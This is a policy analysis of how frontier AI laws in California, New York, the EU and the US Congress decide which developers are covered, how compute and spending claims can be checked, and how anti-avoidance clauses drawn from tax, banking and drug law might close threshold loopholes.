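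Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue for flexibility in *Trust but Verify*. They say that AI changes so quickly that premature rules could entrench policies that don't work, and that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. They would let companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the claims. Regulators could also compare approaches across different frameworks before choosing one. They don't treat SB 53 as sufficient, and want California to strengthen outside assessment and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

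Their argument is strongest for technical details such as tests, which quickly go out of date. It is weaker for basic obligations that don't depend on the latest research, such as putting promised safeguards in place before release or publishing a change before relying on it. The state could set those obligations itself and let companies propose the tests and thresholds, subject to approval.

A state standard would also contain ambiguous words, and companies would still look for favourable readings. But the same words would bind every developer, and because no company would have written them, none could settle their meaning by explaining what it had intended.

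## Who decides whether a company is covered, and what a wrong answer costs

The duties in a frontier AI law apply to a company only once someone has decided that it is covered. Legislators can leave that decision to the company, require the company to notify a regulator, or let the regulator designate companies and models.

California lets each company decide whether it is covered. Under SB 53, a developer counts its own computing operations, adds up its group's revenue and, if it concludes that the law doesn't apply, does nothing. This spares small companies paperwork and costs the state very little, but officials hear only from developers that consider themselves covered. The "trust but verify" approach of Singer, Ziosi and colleagues does little to fix this, because a company that classifies itself as exempt makes no claims for anyone to check.

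The other laws require covered companies to identify themselves. In New York, large frontier developers must file a statement (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*) and renew it every two years (MultiState).

| Law | What the company files | When | Contents | Maximum penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No registration | – | – | – |
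| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Disclosure statement | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Identity, contacts and, for private companies, owners | $1,000 a day |
| EU AI Act | Notification | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross 10^25 operations | Compute estimate and method | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure statement | Yearly, and when ownership of a frontier model changes | Names, offices, owners and contacts | $10,000 a day |

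Only the European filing contains a number that officials can check. The FRONTIER Act's statement would not include training compute, revenue or a list of models. But the Under Secretary would publish the names of the companies that file, so employees and competitors could notice if one was missing. The bill's revenue test exempts laboratories with almost no sales, so this register would show less about who is operating at frontier scale than the essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* predicts.

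New York's fee may also encourage companies to watch each other, because registered developers share the cost of the regulatory office. If six developers split a $6 million bill equally, each pays $1 million. If a seventh developer registered, each of the six would save about $143,000.

Under all four laws, the company still makes the first decision about whether it is covered. The EU also lets the European Commission designate a model that the company hasn't reported, after which the company can no longer rely on its own interpretation of the law. But officials have to find the model first. For a model below the compute threshold, the heavier duties start only when the Commission designates it, which could be long after release.

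### A hiring law that employers applied to themselves

New York City has tried self-classification in Local Law 144, an AI law in force since July 2023. The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

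New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules limit that phrase to employers that rely only on the tool's output, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a different conclusion (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

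Suppose two employers use the same software to score applicants. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and the CV 25%, so the law applies because the score counts most. The second gives the score 33%, the interview 34% and the CV 33%, so the law doesn't apply unless that employer lets the score overrule the rest. Any bias in the software is the same in both cases. Only the employer knows its weights, and it can change them without touching the software.

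*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) measured how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and also checked the employers' profiles on job sites. The sample came mainly from companies that hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's whole job market.

The team found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The researchers also emailed the employers and got 26 replies. In these, 23 companies said the law did not apply to them, and another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

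These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. If all 267 used a covered tool, only 5% had posted the required audit. If only 28 used one, half had complied, and if only 14 did, all had complied. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer was exempt or in breach. The employer might have no such software, or have decided that its software fell outside the definition. It might also still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden a bad result. The students could also have missed a document, and the emails did turn up two more audits.

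The published results may be unrepresentative for the same reason. An audit compares how often a tool selects different groups. If the tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the 0.8 that American officials use as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide the law didn't cover them. Local Law 144 doesn't punish a low ratio, but publishing one could help someone sue under other discrimination laws.

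Public audits remained scarce. By early November 2024, sixteen months after the law took effect, Gerchick et al. (2025) had collected every one they could find, a total of 44 reports.

#### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department.

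Complaints were a weak source of information because applicants rarely know how an employer weighs a score. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department received very few. The department also used the city's technology office inconsistently when deciding whether a tool was covered, despite having little expertise of its own. It has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

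Illinois uses a simpler definition. Since January 2026, its human rights law has required employers to notify employees when they use AI for covered employment decisions. Cunningham and Witt describe no test of how much weight the AI's output must carry. An employer therefore can't avoid the requirement by giving the output less weight, but it may have to search ordinary office software for AI features. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, does include a test of influence. It covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision.

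A threshold of 10^26 operations leaves much less room for interpretation than "substantially assist", and far fewer companies come near it, so self-classification should work better for frontier models than it did for hiring tools. But like the students, a regulator who hears nothing from a developer can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law, because the facts that would settle the question are inside the company.

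Legislators could require companies near the threshold to explain why they consider themselves exempt. For example, a law could require any developer that used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to file a signed statement with its estimate and its reasons, which officials could compare with the evidence. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, took this approach to high-risk systems such as hiring software. A provider that considered its system exempt had to document why and register the system. The Commission later proposed dropping the registration requirement to reduce paperwork.

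### Checking what a company claims

Revenue is the easiest figure to check, because companies already report it in their accounts and tax returns. AI spending is harder to check, since a company decides which costs to attribute to AI. But a regulator could compare the company's figure with what it told investors or claimed for research tax credits. A company that claimed credits on $1.2 billion of AI research would struggle to explain why it reported only $900 million of AI spending under the FRONTIER Act.

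To check a developer's reported compute, an official can start with the cloud bill. Suppose the developer reports 8 × 10^25 operations, but its invoices show 90 million chip-hours on chips that can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, those chips would have performed 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so the reported figure implies they ran at 25% of peak speed. If the company's engineers usually achieve 40%, the total would be 1.3 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold.

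The developer might truthfully answer that it used a third of the hours for unrelated experiments. Training logs could settle this, since they record when each run started, which chips it used and how many tokens it processed. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud bill, but it buys electricity. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 90 million chip-hours would use about 126 gigawatt-hours. A regulator could use the supplier's records to calculate the most computing the company could have done, but not to identify what the chips were doing.

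These checks depend on developers keeping the logs. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires large developers to keep audit reports while a model is deployed and for five years afterward, and to keep redacted information for at least five years. Its transparency and reporting rules don't similarly require them to keep training logs. Adding that requirement would cost little, but the logs would be valuable to anyone who wanted to copy the developer's methods.

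The same bill would give auditors good access, including to records, staff and systems, though the developer could make them work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Their task is to check compliance with the company's framework. Legislators could also require them to check the compute and spending figures that determine coverage. But only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, so this check would still miss a company that wrongly classified itself as small or exempt and never hired one.

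An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has miscounted. SB 53 protects certain employees who report legal violations and lets those who win a retaliation case recover their lawyers' fees, but its main protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who sees the cloud bills, or an engineer who runs the training cluster, may fall outside that group and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections also apply only to employees of a frontier developer, so a worker who reports a suspected miscount could lose them if the company turns out to be below the threshold.

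### When the penalty is worth paying

A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains by breaking the law:

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the regulator catches it and wins, F is the fine, and G is the gain. Local Law 144 shows how small the left side can be. Its highest daily fine is $1,500, which Wright and colleagues convert to a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that, its expected penalty is about $5,500.

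A frontier developer could gain by avoiding a delay. Evans reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion about five months into 2026, or about $129 million a day. Suppose a company of that size has a new model that would raise revenue by 5%, with half of the extra money left after running costs, and that complying with the law would delay release by 30 days. The company would gain about $97 million by wrongly treating the model as exempt and releasing it immediately.

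| Penalty | Maximum fine | Chance of being caught needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| FRONTIER Act, company complies after 30 days | $30 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| FRONTIER Act, company stays silent for a year | $365 million | 27% |
| EU, yearly turnover of $9 billion | $270 million | 36% |
| EU, yearly turnover of $47 billion | $1.41 billion | 7% |

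The FRONTIER Act's $1 million fine applies to each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Long concealment is therefore expensive, but even a short delay is worth avoiding. A company that skipped several duties could owe more than one that skipped a single duty.

The European fine lags behind the company's growth because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $9 billion at the end of 2025, so its turnover for that year was lower. A fine in 2026 could therefore not exceed about $270 million, even though the company's sales had since multiplied. The figures in the table are also maximums. A regulator that usually imposed a tenth of the maximum would need ten times the chance of catching the company to deter it equally.

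SB 53's penalty looks more adequate for the duties it now enforces, which mostly involve writing documents. Suppose a large developer saves $3 million a year by skipping a framework, a transparency report and four quarterly summaries of internal risk. If a court counted six violations and imposed the maximum of $1 million for each, the company would owe $6 million. A 50% chance of being caught would then make the expected penalty equal to the savings.

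The FRONTIER Act may penalize companies less for failing to register than for breaking its other transparency and reporting rules. The general penalty for breaking these rules is up to $1 million a day, but a separate clause sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement. Over a year, that is $3.65 million instead of up to $365 million. The general penalty also covers the registration duty, so a prosecutor could seek the larger amount. The company would argue that Congress had chosen a specific penalty for this breach, and courts often prefer a specific clause to a general one. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the two penalties add together.

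Orders to stop can deter a company better than fines because they take away the gain. The FRONTIER Act would allow prosecutors to seek a court order enforcing its transparency rules. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a company that defied an emergency order over an imminent catastrophic risk would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. In the example, a company that defied such an order for 30 days would face up to $300 million in penalties, about three times its gain, and would find it hard to hide a public release.

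### Enforcement so far

There is little history from which to estimate p. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack was brought under other laws, so the court doesn't have to decide who counts as a frontier developer. The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex has led to no publicly known enforcement action.

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission opened its first Digital Markets Act investigations of Apple and Meta in March 2024 and fined both companies 13 months later. At that pace, an AI Act case opened on the first possible day would end in September 2027.

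## Clauses against avoidance and how courts read them

Fines for breaking a law don't deter companies from avoiding it, because avoidance doesn't break the law. Legislators in other fields have dealt with this by adding anti-avoidance clauses, which apply a law to arrangements made to escape it.

### Transactions with no purpose except tax

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell 1,000 shares held by a company she owned. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have paid tax on them as a dividend. Instead she created a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it six days later and received the shares in the liquidation. The law exempted such transfers from the dividend tax if they were part of a corporate reorganization, and her plan met every element of the law's definition.

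In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Justice Sutherland wrote for the Supreme Court that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits. But he decided that Gregory's plan was not "the thing which the statute intended", because the second company had done no business and Gregory had never meant it to do any.

Later courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) describes the test. When the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose besides that tax. The penalty for failing the test is 20%, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't adequately disclose the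 transaction, and good faith is generally no defence.

The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) concerned a loophole in the 2017 tax law. Over four days in December 2018, a telecommunications company took three steps that created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. It then sold a subsidiary and used those earnings to shield a $2.4 billion gain from tax. The Treasury had tried to close the loophole with a regulation, but the trial judge struck it down for skipping public comment. For the appeal, the government accepted that the company had followed the tax code literally, and the company admitted that the first three steps had no substantial purpose except tax. The company still lost its claim to a refund of nearly $110 million. Two of the three judges treated the steps as one transaction and held that the economic substance doctrine applies to attempts to use the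 code mechanically for a benefit Congress didn't intend.

Judge Allison Eid dissented. She would apply the doctrine only where the tax provision itself depends on economic reality, as provisions that use words such as "loss" and "indebtedness" do. The full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case in August 2026, although three of its twelve judges favoured doing so. The Tax Court has also taken a stricter view than the majority, ruling that judges must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before they apply the two-part test, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025).

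This dispute arose partly because Congress codified the doctrine. Section 7701(o) told courts to decide whether the doctrine was relevant as if the section had never been passed, but earlier courts had never used a separate relevance test. According to a tax lawyer quoted in *The Overreaction to Codification*, the Bush administration had resisted codification because it feared a written version would weaken the courts' power to deal with abuse.

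The doctrine covers only federal tax, so a frontier AI law would need its own clause. Judge Eid's approach suggests that the clause should be explicit. A count of training operations doesn't depend on economic reality the way a "loss" does, so without an explicit clause, a judge who shared her view would have little reason to look beyond the count.

### Britain's double reasonableness test

Section 207 of Britain's *Finance Act 2013* covers an arrangement only if one could reasonably conclude that a tax advantage was its main purpose, or one of its main purposes. That test alone would include much ordinary planning, such as saving for retirement in a tax-free account, so the arrangement must also be "abusive", meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax rules.

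Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks an arrangement unreasonable must still ask whether a sensible person could defend it. If one could, the rule doesn't apply. According to HMRC (2020), the British tax authority, Parliament based the rule largely on a study group's report.

HMRC must take each case to an advisory panel before it uses the rule. Its earlier guidance, HMRC (2018), describes the panel's members as completely independent of HMRC. Courts must take the panel's opinion into account but don't have to follow it. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, concerned a company that paid staff in gold bullion, which they promptly sold for cash. The panel found the scheme was not a reasonable course of action.

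A similar panel of engineers and lawyers could help a court decide whether a strange way of training a model had a sensible technical explanation, which few judges could do alone. But the British test is designed to leave many doubtful arrangements alone, so an AI law that copied it would stop mainly blatant schemes.

### Cash deposits and drug analogues

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Federal law also makes it a crime to "structure" transactions for the purpose of evading those reports, for example by splitting $50,000 into six deposits. Each deposit would be lawful without that purpose.

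In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid a reporting requirement. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. He went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each, which kept every purchase below the banks' own reporting threshold. The law punished only "willful" violations, and the Court held by five votes to four that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, as well as that he meant to avoid the reports. Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring that September.

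The broader law caught many people who were not hiding a crime. In a 2017 review of sampled cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money for structuring, the Treasury's inspector general found that about nine in ten owners had earned the money legally, including some small shopkeepers. In 2019, Congress limited these seizures to money from illegal sources or money structured to hide another crime.

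Drug law relies more on similarity than on purpose. Chemists can alter a banned drug slightly so that it no longer matches the name on the list. Under a 1986 law, prosecutors can treat a new substance as a banned one if people are meant to consume it, its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a banned drug, and its effect is substantially similar or stronger. Prosecutors can use a seller's claim about the effect instead of proving the effect itself.

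Stephen McFadden sold stimulants as "bath salts", with labels stating that they were not for human consumption. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove either that a seller knew the substance was illegal, even if he didn't know its name, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue of a banned drug. The Court added that this requirement reduces any vagueness in the law. In 1992, a federal judge in Colorado had dismissed charges over a drug called AET on vagueness grounds, because chemists couldn't agree whether its structure was substantially similar to that of a banned drug.

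An AI law with an "equivalent capability" test would have the same weakness, because experts could disagree about whether two models with different strengths are equivalent overall.

### Splitting services and splitting companies

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services in order to get below the Act's user thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a company that does this as a gatekeeper. Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, but this failed mainly because of the Act's definitions, so the Commission didn't have to prove Apple's intent.

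The nearest American precedent in AI is section 22606 of California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure stood in the way of penalties, damages or a court order. For example, if a developer had put its model in a subsidiary with $1 million in the bank and had no good reason for doing so, a court could have collected a $20 million penalty from the parent.

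The clause would have determined who paid the penalty after a violation, but not whom the law covered. If two subsidiaries had each done half of a training run and neither counted as a developer, there would have been no violation and therefore no penalty.

The bill's definition of a "person" might have solved that problem. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined the term to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two subsidiaries that trained one model together could have counted as a single developer without any proof that they meant to avoid the law. SB 53 doesn't appear to have kept that phrase.

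The clause also applied only "to the maximum extent allowed by law", and states differ on when a court may disregard a company's separate legal identity. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024) describes an act that narrowed this power for affiliated businesses in the same year that California tried to widen it. Courts often apply the law of the state where a company is registered, so a developer might have chosen to register in a state where this power is narrower.

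### When a standard costs less than a rule

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argues that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. Somebody must research the right answer before writing a rule. Under a standard, companies pay lawyers to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to work out the answer.

Suppose a detailed rule on which models are dangerous costs $20 million to research and $100,000 for each decision under it. A standard costs $2 million to write and $1 million for each decision. The two cost the same when

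20 + 0.1n = 2 + n,

where n is the number of decisions and the costs are in millions of dollars. That gives n = 20. If there are five decisions a year and new training methods make the rule obsolete after two years, n is only 10. The rule then costs $21 million and the standard $12 million. If the same rule lasted ten years, n would be 50, and the rule would cost $25 million against $52 million.

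Kaplow's argument therefore seems to favour standards for frontier AI, which has few companies and changes quickly. But having few companies also makes a standard less useful, because courts gradually turn a standard into something like a rule by deciding cases, and a dozen developers may not produce enough lawsuits for that. The stakes of each developer's decisions also matter. If a court decides two years later that a developer should have taken precautions, it can order the developer to pay but cannot recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

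David Weisbach, a tax scholar, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) for combining a rule with an anti-avoidance standard. A simple rule that works for common transactions may tax a rare one too lightly, and people will then seek out that transaction until it's no longer rare. Under rules alone, legislators must write detailed provisions for transactions that hardly anyone would otherwise make. A standard that removes the benefit of such transactions lets them keep the rule simple. The House report on the 2010 law, as quoted by the Tenth Circuit, similarly concludes that a purely rule-based tax system is "incapable of preventing all unintended consequences".

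New York's abandoned distillation clause supports Weisbach's point. Its drafters tried to describe one way around the compute threshold and left at least four others open. An anti-avoidance standard could cover all of them in a sentence, and most developers could still use the 10^26 threshold to determine before training whether the law applied.

His argument only partly fits AI training. Gregory's six-day company had no use except to save tax, but most techniques that reduce training compute also save a lot of money. A court would often have to separate a developer's wish to avoid regulation from its wish to save money.

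### How judges treat unclear text

American judges usually start with the ordinary meaning of a law's words, and two recent gun cases show how much the wording matters. Federal law bans most machine guns, which it defines as weapons that fire more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun by making the trigger bounce rapidly against the shooter's finger. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the trigger still functions once for each shot, so a rifle with a bump stock isn't a machine gun. The dissenters thought this reading defeated the law's obvious purpose.

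The next year, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Court considered kits of unfinished parts that sellers had treated as outside the definition of a firearm. One novice had built a working gun from such a kit in 21 minutes. This time the government won. Seven justices agreed that at least some kits fit the definition, which covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire.

Like the trigger definition, SB 53's compute test ("greater than 10^26") describes an exact technical fact. A judge who followed *Cargill* would probably not apply it to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous the model was. The law's purpose would matter more in reading a looser phrase, such as "designed for generality of output". Legislators who want the law to cover a model that is one short training run away from the threshold should write that into the text, as Congress did for guns.

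Judges read criminal laws more narrowly. Under the rule of lenity, if a law is still ambiguous after a court has tried to interpret it, the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt. The majority in *Ratzlaf* wrote that it would have applied this rule in the defendant's favor if the law had been ambiguous. Lenity should matter little under SB 53, whose penalties are civil, but could matter a great deal under the Sanders bill, which includes prison terms. It can also affect civil cases if the same definition applies in criminal cases, as it did in a 1992 Supreme Court case about the tax on short-barrelled rifles.

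A separate constitutional doctrine lets courts strike down a law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Courts apply it less strictly to civil rules for businesses, which can afford legal advice and can often ask a regulator what a rule means. A law is also more likely to survive if officials must prove intent. An anti-avoidance clause with a purpose test and civil penalties would therefore be fairly safe from a vagueness challenge, but one that sent people to prison for building an "equivalent" model would not be.

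#### After Loper Bright

For forty years, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though an agency's reasoning may still persuade them. If Congress left "frontier model" unclear, a federal regulator could not count on courts accepting its interpretation.

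Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. A judge then checks whether the agency stayed within that authority and acted reasonably. The FRONTIER Act grants such authority by calling for criteria for "substantial modification". An anti-avoidance clause could also direct an agency to specify which arrangements the clause covers.

*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute on administrative procedure, so it doesn't bind state courts interpreting state law. California's Supreme Court held in 1998, in a case brought by Yamaha, that the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on factors such as the agency's expertise and consistency. That rule helps little with SB 53, because no agency has a general power to define the law's terms, and the Attorney General would be arguing for an interpretation as one side in a lawsuit.

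#### European courts

EU judges read a provision's wording together with its context and aims, and they compare its versions in different languages. They also apply a general principle against abuse of law. In the *Emsland-Stärke* case (2000), a German company collected EU subsidies for exporting potato starch to Switzerland, then brought the starch straight back. The Court of Justice held that the company could lose the subsidies, even though it had met the formal conditions, if the payments didn't serve the rules' purpose and the company had created those conditions artificially to get the money.

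An EU court would therefore be more willing than an American one to look behind a compute figure. The wording of the law would still limit the court, and Apple succeeded in having its operating systems counted separately on that basis. The Court of Justice also noted that a penalty needs a clear legal basis, but that having to repay a subsidy isn't a penalty. A developer facing a fine under the AI Act could rely on that distinction.

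### A model clause for a compute threshold

A clause for an American state law might read:

1. This section applies to an arrangement if it is reasonable to conclude, in all the circumstances, that a main purpose of the arrangement was to keep a model's training compute, or any person's share of it, at or below 10^26 operations.
2. If the model's capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk are equivalent to those of a frontier model, this law applies as if the model were a frontier model and as if all those who trained it under the arrangement were one frontier developer.
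3. An arrangement includes any series of steps, whether or not a contract requires them.

The purpose test comes from the British rule, and the equivalence test resembles the drug analogue law. The part about a series of steps follows section 7701(o) and stops a company from defending each step separately.

#### An honest efficiency gain

Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that halves the compute needed, so it uses 8 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 1.6 × 10^26. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, this saves about $111 million. The model passes the equivalence test, but the laboratory's purpose was obviously to save money, so the clause shouldn't apply.

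The case could be harder if an executive had written in an email that the new method "also keeps us out of SB 53". The Attorney General could then argue that avoidance was a main purpose alongside the savings. Changing "a main purpose" to "the main purpose" would protect the laboratory, but it would also help any company that could show that its commercial motive was slightly larger.

Suppose a developer planned a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 solely because of the law. The clause covers this if the model is equivalent to a frontier model, but whether it should is debatable, because stopping short of a threshold is arguably a choice the law allows. A British appeal judge made a similar point about tax reliefs, according to Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management*: claiming an advantage that a law specifically grants can't by itself trigger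 an anti-abuse rule. Legislators who agree could add the British requirement that the arrangement be abusive, but a developer could then stop at 9.9 × 10^25 every time.

#### A distilled copy

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, distils it into a student with 2 × 10^25 and sells only the student. If the student performs equally well and costs $100 million a year to run, compared with $500 million for the teacher, the annual saving of $400 million fully explains the decision. The developer avoids only the light duties for the student, and a court would be unlikely to call that a main purpose.

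The clause would work only in an unusual case, such as a student model that was as large and expensive to run as its teacher. Legislators could instead presume avoidance whenever a developer distils its own frontier model, and let the developer prove otherwise. But nearly every developer would succeed if cost savings were enough to rebut the presumption. If they weren't, the clause would in effect be a rule about distillation, and it would be simpler to write that rule openly.

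#### A split company

Two subsidiaries share an office and a team of engineers. One uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model, then hands it to the other, which trains it for another 6 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but each subsidiary claims that it used too little compute to be a frontier developer.

This is why the draft mentions "any person's share" of the compute. Without those words, the companies could reply that they never tried to keep the model's own total below the threshold. Handing over a half-trained model has no obvious technical benefit, so avoidance is the natural explanation, and the clause treats the two companies as one developer. It would also cover unrelated companies that agreed to divide a run this way, but not a group that splits to get below the $500 million revenue test, because the draft concerns only compute.

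### The cost to honest companies

The clause makes 10^26 a less certain boundary. A developer that trains a strong model with 9 × 10^25 operations for ordinary reasons can no longer rely on the number alone. It may have to test the model for equivalence and keep records of why it chose that amount of compute.

Critics of the economic substance doctrine make the same complaint. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* argues that courts should apply the doctrine narrowly because tax influences many innocent decisions. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* (2026) warns that the ruling gives tax officials "practical carte blanche" in the Tenth Circuit. It advises clients to keep contemporaneous evidence of their non-tax reasons for each transaction.

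That advice exposes a weakness in any purpose test, because a company with good lawyers will have many commercial reasons on file, while a careless but innocent one may have only the executive's email. Judges can partly correct for this by giving more weight to what an arrangement achieved than to what people wrote about it.

The best reply to the complaint is that a company in doubt about whether it is covered can comply. Under SB 53, a small developer would then take on only the light duties. A large developer would spend about $3 million a year on compliance, by the earlier estimate, which is small compared with the cost of training. Developers far below the threshold can ignore the clause, since few of their models would meet the equivalence test.

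Legislators can reduce the uncertainty further by letting a developer describe its plan to a regulator and get a binding answer before training. This would be practical with a dozen or so companies near the threshold, though a state such as California would first have to give an agency that job. Penalties could also depend on disclosure, as they do under section 7701(o). A developer that told officials about an unusual arrangement at the start, and was later ruled to be covered by the law, would have to comply from then on but pay little or no penalty for the past.

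This reply depends on the duties being light. If the law banned models above the threshold, or delayed their release by six months, a company that complied just to be safe would give up much of what it had spent money to build.

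## Who can move the threshold, before and after enactment

A threshold goes out of date even if every developer counts honestly, so an anti-avoidance clause can't keep it current. The group of models above 10^26 operations changes each year because training runs are getting larger and any given ability takes less computation to train. Legislators therefore have to decide who may change the figure. Companies have a strong interest in that decision, and in the wording of the definition before it becomes law.

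### Why any fixed figure drifts

The most widely cited projections come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its median scenario assumes that the compute of the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. In that scenario, about 30 notable models exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and 235 do by 2030. If investment levels off, the counts are 10 in 2027 and 61 in 2030. If it booms, they are 80 and 528.

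These projections date from May 2025, and there appears to be no newer public count to check them against. A separate list by Epoch AI, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models above 10^25 operations. Only two of them have an estimate above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labels speculative. Eight others have no estimate. Growth in hardware still suggests more large runs, since new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

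The number of models can rise faster than the number of regulated companies. The 33 models came from 12 developers, and a company with ten frontier models writes one framework. The revenue test in the state laws also exempts small developers from the heavier duties, however many models cross the compute threshold. But the projections leave out models that never become public, and they count a base model and its fine-tuned versions once, though a law may require a new report for each version.

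Gains in training efficiency are a reason to lower the threshold, even as the largest training runs grow. On Epoch AI's trend, the largest run would grow from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 operations in early 2025 to about 10^28 in early 2027. A legislator who wanted to cover only models with at least a tenth of that compute would raise the threshold to 10^27. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which is at the low end of the estimates, an ability that took 10^26 operations in early 2025 would take only 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A legislator who wanted to keep covering that ability would lower the threshold to that figure. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 90, so whoever updates the figure needs to know which aim the law has.

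### Powers to update

*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. It says legislators are reluctant to allow updates because sudden changes may disrupt companies' plans, an agency may stretch the law far beyond its purpose, and a state agency may lack the expertise. It suggests regular reviews, a competent official with enough resources, and a purpose clause that limits how far the definition can move.

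The European Union gives its regulator the most freedom. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a measure that the EU's legislators have authorised it to write. Maldonado notes that the article expressly mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission must first consult national experts. The change then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer. Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the Commission.

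The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power to change the threshold. One group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10^26. By Epoch AI's estimates, that would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from at least 23 of the 33 models on its list. The Commission could still designate some of those models individually, but it would have to justify each designation.

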